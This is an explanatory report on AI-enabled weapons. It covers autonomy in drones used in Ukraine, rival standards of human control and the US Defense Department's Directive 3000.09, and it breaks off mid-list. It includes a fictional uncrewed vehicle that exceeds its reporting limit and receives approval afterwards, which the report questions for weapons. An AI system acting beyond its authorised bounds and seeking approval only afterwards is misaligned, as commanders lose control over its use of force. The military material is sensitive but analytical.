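# Human control and safety culture for AI-enabled weapons

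## AI-enabled weapons and the decision to fire

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or the software directing one, that uses artificial intelligence to find, identify, choose or attack targets. The best-known examples are drones, uncrewed aircraft that often carry just a camera and an explosive charge and blow up with their target. Armed forces also use AI in missiles and in command software that matches targets to weapons. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

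Most of these drones still have a pilot, but an onboard computer is taking over more of the pilot's work, and in some weapons it now picks the target. The software compares the camera image with patterns it has learned from examples and gives each match a score. If the score passes a limit that the weapon's makers or users set beforehand, the weapon attacks, even if no person has looked at that particular truck or fuel tank.

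Several kinds of rule govern who may decide to fire, and public argument often confuses them. Law, chiefly the international law of armed conflict, binds states and their soldiers through treaties and custom. Policy is what a government requires of its own ministries and forces, such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how it fights. Rules of engagement are the orders for one operation that fix when, where and against whom troops may use force. A weapon can therefore be lawful but violate a ministry's policy, or comply with both even though the armed force has no doctrine on how to use it.

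### One attack, step by step

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. Armies divide it in different ways, but five steps are enough here: detect, identify, decide, engage and assess.

Bondar and Mande count three to six people in a single strike with a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. They include an engineer who prepares the charge. For example, video from a reconnaissance drone might show something under the trees. An operator watching the feed identifies it as an enemy truck and not a farmer's. A commander judges whether the truck is worth attacking and who else is nearby, and gives the order. The pilot flies the first-person-view drone into the truck, and another drone overhead films the result.

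Other weapons hand some of these steps to a machine:

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone that guides itself over the last stretch | Loitering munition that searches an area | Air defence system in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person | Person, often with software marking likely targets | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person, often with a suggestion from software | Machine | Machine |
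| Decide | Person | Person | Machine, within limits people set before launch | Machine, unless the crew steps in |
| Engage | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person | Person, if another sensor has a view | Machine first, then the crew |

In the second column, the pilot chooses the target by marking it on the screen, and the software then follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, describes how this tracking keeps a drone on course even if the target moves or the radio link drops.

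A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensor finds something that fits a description. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists several weapons that choose their own final target within limits that people have set, including the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar. The people who launch a Harpy choose an area and a kind of target, but not a particular radar, and the radar it hits may not have been switched on at launch. They still make a decision, but they make it earlier, and it covers targets nobody has yet seen.

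Air defence crews hand over the decision because they have so little time. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles seconds from the ship, and the US Army's Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Both can engage targets on their own once a crew activates them and allows it, as Boyd, Conn and Trabucco (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry*, point out, and neither contains any AI in the modern sense. (Patriot batteries have also shot down friendly aircraft, under human supervision.)

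The five steps need not all happen in one machine, either, and Boyd and colleagues think a distributed system is more likely. In their example, a piloted drone with recognition software sends a target's details to a command centre, where more software ranks thousands of targets and picks the best-placed weapon. A missile battery then receives the order to fire. People work at several points along that chain, but quite possibly none of them assesses the attack as a whole.

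### Degrees of autonomy

The most widely used definition, from the US Defense Department, describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Harpy is an example. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A drone that homes in on a truck its pilot marked is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its navigation. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement, and the standard example is Phalanx with an attentive crew.

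A second vocabulary describes the person's role in an attack. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack. A person *on the loop* can veto attacks that the machine starts on its own. A person *out of the loop* can do neither once the weapon is active. The two vocabularies overlap but don't match exactly, because the first describes what a weapon can do and the second describes how a crew is using it. A Patriot crew, for example, can require its own approval for every shot and then switch to automatic fire later the same day.

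The phrase "last-mile autonomy", popular with drone makers, further blurs the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Wood and colleagues identify two meanings. The first is a weapon that makes the final selection itself, within tight limits that operators have set. The second is a fall-back for when the link to the operator fails. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones, for example, sells a module that it says keeps the aim precise after communication is lost. A drone remains semi-autonomous if the fall-back only holds course to a target the pilot has already marked. But if the fall-back searches for a new target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, and the pilot may have no way of knowing.

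None of these definitions mentions AI. Lundgren and Wood observe that the American one covers missile interceptors that have been in service for decades, and even landmines. A government can also define the term narrowly enough to exclude its own weapons. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since loosened that wording. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition that is close to the American one but covers only lethal systems, meaning those able to engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

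### What is in use in late 2026

The narrow functions are routine in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande name automatic target recognition and navigation assistance. Navigation by camera is an old idea that has become very cheap. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched the ground below against stored images in the 1980s, and that the control unit handling such data in Russia's Kh-101 missile weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job.

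Both armies also run software that connects the drones. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to the June CSIS figures. Its system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians, and helps units tell friend from foe. Russia is issuing its own equivalent, Svod, to front-line units. In such a system, according to Marina Miron of King's College London, software places what a drone detects on a live map and the nearest artillery unit gets a notification (Dominican Republic Post, *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, 2026, a reprint of an Al Jazeera report). Both sides maintain that a commander then chooses among the options the software offers. Miron says it is "impossible to find out" how far that is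 true.

Accounts differ on whether anyone has fielded a *fully* autonomous drone, even within one paper. Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" ("edge" means on board the drone) and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Some pages later, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Two months earlier, in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar had written "likely fielded".

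The statements can be reconciled, although Bondar and Mande do not do so. They envision a fully autonomous machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, identifies the target and chooses how to strike. The American definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets, so a drone could meet it while falling well short of what Bondar and Mande describe.

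The V2U may meet it. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service took captured examples apart and calls the ability to search for and select targets the drone's key feature. The April CSIS report adds that the drones lack the communication parts an operator would need, and that they have picked targets independently and flown in groups, apparently tracking one another by painted markings. However, Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a communication part, a modem that works through a Ukrainian mobile network. The modem may serve only for navigation or for sending pictures home, or later versions may have dropped it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*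 (2025) sensibly adds the caveat "if these reports are true".

The best-documented single case involves another Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one exploded at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drones in that attack were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six emitted no radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack.

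These findings are not equally strong. A missing antenna proves that nobody was steering the drone, but not that the drone chose its own target. A Tomahawk also flies without anyone steering it, to a point that people chose. The code is the more important evidence, but outsiders have to rely on the Ukrainian experts' reading of it. The reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other wrecks, and the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that this drone hit a wall and blew up before it reached its target.

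If the Ukrainian reading is right, an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it looked for something it had learned to recognise, probably a propane tank. If the station counts as the target, a person selected it and the weapon looks semi-autonomous, but if the tank does, the machine selected it. The American definition does not specify how large a target is, and much of the dispute over "full" autonomy results from this ambiguity.

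Ukraine has also run experiments. In June 2026, the head of the drone maker Aero Center told New Scientist about a single test two years earlier. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) notes the test, and InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) retells the story in more detail. Quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode that attacked any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. This account comes from the manufacturer, which inferred the cause of death from the bodies. A Ukrainian commander in the same article said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has since said that Ukraine is testing drones that select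 their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea.

There is less dispute about scale. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026 the two armies used machine vision in large numbers only for the final approach, after an operator had chosen the target. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) likewise wrote in September that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not arrived, but considered hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years. The Russian command says openly that it wants more. In August, deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said that Russia was paying special attention to modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

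### Why jamming and a shortage of operators push towards autonomy

A piloted drone needs a radio link to send video and receive commands. Jammers overwhelm that link with noise, and hills and buildings block it. Both problems tend to be worst at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low towards a target that may have its own jammer. Software that takes over for those last seconds lets the drone finish its attack without the link, and the pilot still chooses the target.

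A drone that loses contact with its operator ten minutes from the front can still fly to fixed coordinates by comparing terrain images, but it can hit a moving target only if it can find the target itself. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN see this as a main reason for Russia's interest in full autonomy. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a long chain of radio relays, long-range drones can attack only targets whose positions are known in advance. Full autonomy would let them find and attack vehicles far behind the front. A fully autonomous drone also has no control link for a defender to attack, which is why Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* calls the V2U "essentially impossible to jam".

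Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and their control link is just as immune to jamming, according to the same article. The pilot keeps control until the moment of impact, but the cable limits how far the drone can fly.

Neither a cable nor homing over the last stretch eases the shortage of people, since each drone still needs its crew until the final seconds. Each strike takes three to six people, so an army that can build more drones than it can crew gains little from building more. Ukraine "is running out of soldiers", according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, and Russia has growing trouble replacing its losses. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists less reliance on operators and faster decisions among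 the gains both armies hope for. To save much labour, one person has to launch many drones without choosing a target for each. Semi-autonomous weapons can deal with close-range jamming, but the labour shortage puts more pressure on armies to remove the human decision, because making that decision is part of the labour they need to save.

Recognition software, however, becomes less reliable the further a scene departs from its training examples. Boyd and colleagues gave this in late 2025 as the reason people still piloted the drones in Ukraine. The Molfar and AIN researchers doubt that it will hold Russia back, arguing that even with an error rate of 25 percent, the number of drones would make up for the mistakes. Under that reasoning, hitting a wrong target only wastes a drone, so the argument appeals most to an army that gives little weight to who else is in the area.

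## What human control of a weapon means

Many governments say they want to keep a person in charge of the decision to fire, but they disagree about what that person has to do. Four competing standards lead to different conclusions, even about weapons that have been in service for decades.

### The rival standards

The simplest definition of human control is that a person must be in the loop. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace the phrase to the 1950s, when engineers were fitting human operators into the control loops of machines such as an aircraft's navigation computer. One engineer they quote noted that a designer can rely on the operator to make the most of even an inadequate control system, so a system can have a person in the loop and still be inadequate.

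A rule that a human must be "in the loop" requires one positive act before each attack but sets no standard for the quality of that act. It forbids the radar-hunting Harpy, and Phalanx in automatic mode, but permits an approval from someone who hasn't looked at the screen. Researchers who study how people supervise machinery use finer scales, and Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted one of these to weapons for a group of scientists who campaign for the control of robotic weapons.

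The US Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording kept from the 2012 version. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, explains that the appropriate level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better, as when Phalanx shoots down a missile faster and more accurately than a gunner could. The standard therefore sets no universal minimum of human involvement, and it permits weapons that pick their own targets, which a strict in-the-loop rule forbids.

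The same paper explains why the Americans prefer "judgment" to "control". An operator can control every function of a weapon and still press the button by reflex. A machine can also take control away from a person and serve that person's wishes better. For example, the US Air Force has a system that takes the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns them to the pilot. This is a good example but an easy one, because the pilot clearly wants to avoid a crash. When a drone finds a truck, it is often unclear what the commander would want.

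The phrase *meaningful human control* began as a reply to the British government. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on its own sensor data, and that such an attack could be "entirely legal". In March 2013, a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, set the two statements side by side and asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the group with coining the phrase, which other campaigners and some states soon took up.

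Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive human act to start the attack, and people who answer for the outcome. Three years later, Roff and Moyes reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016): a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not in control. This standard is stricter than "in the loop" because it rules out thoughtless approval. It is also looser, because one attack may cover several objects without the operator approving each of them. However, the machine may not go on from one attack to the next without fresh human judgment.

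The favoured wording at the UN talks is now "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding standard using either that wording or the older one, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States rejected the words "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care". Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. Major DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) supports the campaigners' phrase, arguing for meaningful human control of AI by the US Defense Department.

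The newest standard, *meaningful human command*, comes in two versions that have little in common beyond the name. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, starts with machines that work too fast or too slowly for people to follow, such as an automatic cyber defence or a submarine drone crossing empty ocean. Careful moral reasoning can't be hurried, so Devitt proposes doing it beforehand. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work with a weapon in trials and in simulations slowed down or sped up to human pace, then set out what it may do in an "advance control directive". Many advocates of human control would reject the gap this allows between decision and attack. The medical comparison also has a weakness, because commanders, unlike patients, would be deciding what happens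 to other people's bodies.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why but letting them work out how. It proposes that machines receive orders the same way. In its fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, any change of route that would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent, the vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves partway through the detour.

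Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, which it surely is for an ambulance. They also want command to extend to weapons, within tested and certified bounds. But a weapon with the same freedom could exceed its limits and get approval afterwards, which no other standard here would permit.

### What control depends on

Supporters of different standards produce similar lists of conditions. Hepworth and colleagues draw four from the literature on meaningful human control: trained and informed operators, a real means of intervening, a well-tested and predictable weapon, and a framework of accountability. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) groups the practical limits by whether they apply to the weapon's settings, the environment in which people use it, or what operators can do while it is running.

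Article 36 (2016) says the user of a weapon should know which objects its software will accept as targets, including any the commander did not intend, and what the warhead does when it detonates. A large blast and a narrow armour-piercing jet put different people at risk. The user also has to know who and what is in the area, because a weapon's predictability depends on where it is used. For example, software that behaves predictably over open sea may not do so in a town.

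That knowledge goes out of date. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that people must exercise control at the time of an attack, rather than long before it, because they have to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain as circumstances change. Article 36 reasons that in equally complex environments, a larger search area and a longer search always mean less control. After launch, people may enter the area or the commander's intentions may change. But the same search area and duration can allow different degrees of control in different places, because a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a few streets.

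Limits on target type can also reduce the risk to civilians. Some radar emissions rarely come from civilian objects, so searching for them is much safer than searching for trucks. Devitt notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross would go further and ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets.

Human Rights Watch objects to relying on a kill switch because the power to stop a weapon is useful only if there is time to use it. Roff and Moyes are less strict than one might expect of campaigners. They accept that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another machine could intervene. They might therefore accept a munition that breaks off its attack by itself when it detects a bus, even though nobody is watching.

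The condition that a person must answer for the result is more controversial. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, objects in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* that assigning responsibility after an attack can't be a form of control, because it has no effect on how the weapon behaves during the attack. Roff and Moyes had already argued that people who expect to face consequences take more care beforehand. That works only if they could have done something differently. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns of operators who are held liable but have no practical ability to intervene, while senior leaders plead that they didn't know enough. Accountability therefore depends on the other conditions being met.

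### Why the person is there, and when

These lists don't explain the purpose of involving a person. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, a three-page comment in a scientific journal, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2025) complains that most policy proposals rely on "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" although people can exert control over AI in various ways. Davidovic therefore wants a taxonomy of the purposes, types and targets of human engagement. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic also works, this means stating why a person should be involved, what kind of involvement is wanted, and what the policy governs. The answers then determine where to put people, what information they need and what kind of oversight suits them.

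What the rule "a person must approve every strike" requires depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to catch the software's mistakes, the person needs time and a second source of information, such as another camera. If it is to make somebody answerable for the strike, the person needs authority to refuse and a record of what they knew. If it is to ensure that only a moral agent decides to kill, the person has to know that there are people at the target and think about them. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini assign people three roles that roughly match these purposes: "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor".

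If recognition software becomes more accurate than its operators, there will be less reason to have a human check for errors, and someday there may be none, but the case for having a human who is responsible doesn't depend on accuracy. A policy that requires human control without saying why gives no guidance on what to do when the software improves.

A policy needs to specify the weapon as well as the human roles. Wood and colleagues want debates to name the particular system at issue, and they cite a 2025 work by Davidovic as an example of using "AI" imprecisely. They have a point, because the roles open to a person depend heavily on the weapon. For example, nobody can usefully double-check Phalanx in the seconds before a missile hits the ship.

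Humans can exercise control over a weapon at three stages. During design, engineers decide what the software can recognise and what it does when an identification is uncertain. At activation, a commander decides whether to use the weapon at a particular time and place against particular targets. During the attack, an operator may be able to watch and stop it. Trabucco illustrates this with an imaginary drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone sends the operator a request to fire. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six civilians.

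Trabucco thinks that whether the operator had control is the wrong question. Designers made a drone that could fire without an answer from the operator, and a planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. The designers also shape what the operator does in those fifteen seconds. An operator may decide differently if the screen shows a 95 percent chance of an enemy rather than the equivalent 5 percent chance of a mistake.

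Filler draws a more permissive conclusion from the same observation, arguing that a commander who authorises a weapon to attack certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the execution of the attack but kept responsibility for it, however fast the weapon works. Article 36 replies that the law of armed conflict requires people to judge each attack on a specific military objective, in the circumstances of the moment, and that nobody can program this judgment in advance.

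Decisions made at design and activation matter, and a sleepy operator can't repair bad ones. But the people who make these decisions can't account for facts that arise later. How much this matters depends on how much can change between the decision and the explosion, so it varies from weapon to weapon.

### Three test cases

Each of the following cases separates the standards in a different way.

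| Standard | A munition searches a bounded area for radars for 30 minutes | A drone loses its link after a person chose its target | An operator approves every recommendation unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Fails | Passes if the drone keeps to that target | Passes |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Probably passes | Passes if the attack still matches what the operator intended | Fails, though the weapon itself may comply |
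| Meaningful human control | Depends on the area and on what counts as one attack | Passes for seconds, doubtful for longer | Fails |
| Meaningful human command | Passes if the commander prepared properly | Passes, possibly even if the drone changes its plan | Depends on what the commander decided earlier |

**The radar search.** Like the Harpy, this weapon fails a strict in-the-loop rule. The United States defends both of the weapon's safeguards, the boundary and the radar signature, and adds that many states have used weapons that home in on enemy radar. But its argument for boundaries uses an example where the whole area is a lawful target, comparing a munition confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same complex. A stretch of countryside containing a radar is not a lawful target as a whole, so the case for this weapon depends mostly on the signature.

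The signature that identifies a radar doesn't show who is standing beside it. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in half an hour, so to know who might be near the radar at the end of the search, the commander would need to know about traffic far outside the search area at the start. That may be feasible in a desert. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) uses the example of a missile that can select and attack tanks to raise the more general question of whether the concern is how people use such a weapon rather than its type.

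The principle of meaningful human control supports two answers. Article 36 accepts that an attack may include several strikes on several objects if it is limited in space and time, so a half-hour search of a small, empty area could be one attack under human control. But the group also insists that a person must assess the specific military objective at the time, and nobody has assessed a radar that was switched off at launch. Advocates of human command would look mainly at what happened before launch. Devitt would want the commander to have learned in trials how the munition behaves and to be confident that it can identify legitimate targets.

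**The lost link.** If the drone loses its link and carries on towards the truck that its operator marked, the in-the-loop rule is satisfied because a person has approved this attack. The operator can no longer call it off, which is also true of an artillery shell, but the drone's flight lasts longer. Article 36 says that some capacity to intervene may be necessary for systems that run for longer, but doesn't specify how long is too long. The United States counts even an attack on an authorised target as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since approval, for example because of a ceasefire. Its directive also requires a weapon that can't finish in the intended time to stop or ask for further instructions, so a drone with no link would have to stop.

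If the drone can't find the marked truck and picks another, it fails the in-the-loop test. Article 36 would also object, because it holds that a machine must not set its own military objective without human authorisation. The word "appropriate" doesn't settle the matter by itself, so US policy has to rely on more detailed rules. Under the version of human command that Hepworth and colleagues propose, whether the drone may switch trucks depends on the order. "Destroy that truck" wouldn't allow it, but "stop supplies reaching the bridge" might.

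When an operator approves strikes without reading them, only the in-the-loop rule is satisfied, which is the best argument against using that rule alone. Meaningful human control was designed to exclude this case. The United States also writes that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". Yet the central sentence of its directive is about how engineers design a weapon, and a weapon can allow judgment that its operator never uses, so preventing reflexive approval is left to training and commanders.

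The Lieber Institute describes reports of a similar case in Gaza, where Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The system reportedly had an error rate of around 10 percent. At that pace, one operator could approve 180 targets in an hour. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. Under the command standard, the approvals may not matter if a commander has already thought through which targets are acceptable, but they can't replace that thinking if nobody has done it.

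Reading the recommendation might not be enough, either. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a target proposed by a neural network whose reasoning they can't understand. An operator who can't follow the reasoning can still check the proposal against independent video of the target, but can't if all they have is a name and a score.

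### Are the standards too vague to bind anyone?

Each camp accuses the other of vagueness. Human Rights Watch (2023) says the US missed the chance to clear up ambiguities in its 2012 directive when it revised the text, and the Arms Control Association notes that the revision still doesn't clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation told the UN talks in 2025 that states interpret "human control" and its variants differently, and that combining the terms into a single standard leaves even more room for different readings. Trabucco also finds no consensus on the threshold for meaningful control.

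The radar search example supports the critics, because two people could both accept the principle of meaningful human control, agree on every fact about the munition and still disagree about whether the munition satisfies it. A ministry that has already bought the weapon will presumably prefer to conclude that it does.

The usual defence of vague wording is that a precise rule would suit some weapons and be absurd for others. Requiring thirty seconds of human deliberation would be modest for a loitering munition over a city, but would leave a ship that relies on Phalanx too little time to stop an incoming missile. The United States adds that technical progress could soon make any fixed standard obsolete. Article 36 defends its phrase "meaningful human control" by arguing that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague, so the choice of adjective matters less than agreeing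 on the elements of control that give it content. The group never offered the phrase as a finished rule. Roff and Moyes concede that where to draw the line is a political decision and not a purely technical one.

Precise wording can also fail to restrict anything. China announced support for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues point out that it defined them by criteria no plausible weapon would meet. Vague terms like "meaningful" and "judgment" at least exclude obvious cases, such as an operator who never reads the screen.

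The law of armed conflict already relies on vague standards. Commanders must not cause civilian harm that is "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and Article 36 observes that nobody can explain exactly when harm becomes excessive. People make the rule more definite by applying it, disputing the results and recording some of them. A standard for human control could become more definite in the same way, but only if outsiders can see how governments apply it. Article 36 complained in 2013 that Britain published neither its legal reviews of new weapons nor its rules of engagement. If such decisions stay secret, each government can keep deciding for itself what "meaningful" or "appropriate" control requires, and outsiders can't tell whether the standard has ever stopped a weapon.

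## What military rules require today

The most detailed public rules on autonomy in weapons are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, whose latest published version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to CSIS, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive. No new text had appeared by early December.

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing a new command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. Unless the Pentagon has revised its 2023 directive without making the change public, the command will start work under those rules.

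### What the directive covers

The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber systems.

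The exclusion of systems that aren't weapons is harder to apply. In the distributed attack that Boyd and colleagues imagine, the directive covers the guided missile but perhaps not the command-centre software that picks its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it equally unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to a commander. CSIS would resolve this by treating the whole chain of software as a weapon system.

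### What it demands of weapons and crews

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to a weapon's design. A separate sentence requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

Each armed service must test its weapons' hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the whole system is running. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The directive doesn't quantify this, but it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also calls for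 "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements and specifies that this doesn't mean minimizing risk by never attacking anything.

A weapon must also complete its attack within limits on time, area and other factors that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The text sets no maximum, so a commander may intend a search of ten minutes or ten hours. The text also doesn't explain what ending an engagement involves. This matters for a drone carrying explosives, which still has to come down somewhere if it ends its attack over a city.

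Screens and controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs, which the machine will take, and how to switch functions on and off. The services certify that operators have been trained and must keep teaching crews what the weapon can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it.

Weapons that use AI must meet the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and follow its plan for responsible AI. One principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the watchdog surveyed included target-recognition weapons. The office that oversees responsible AI had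 filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### Does US policy require a human in the loop?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials sometimes say it does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), one official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The word "loop" doesn't occur in the directive, and much of the text is a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that a person must assess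 the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

The belief that the United States bans autonomous weapons is also wrong. Lawfare calls it a widespread misperception, found even inside the Defense Department. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023), and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that have claimed otherwise. The mistake is understandable, because weapons whose targets an operator selects are exempt from the directive's most demanding review. This gives a programme manager who is short of time a good reason to keep a person choosing targets. But a future manager with more time, or a more urgent need for a weapon that selects its own targets, may accept the review.

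The difference mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let them power fully autonomous weapons, because it considered today's models too unreliable. It was asking for a stricter rule than the directive contains, since the directive would allow such a weapon if it passed review. (The Congressional Research Service notes that the department isn't publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.)

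### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, twice. A programme first has to establish whether its weapon is exempt. The directive exempts four kinds of use:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, provided they shoot at objects and not at people;
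- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

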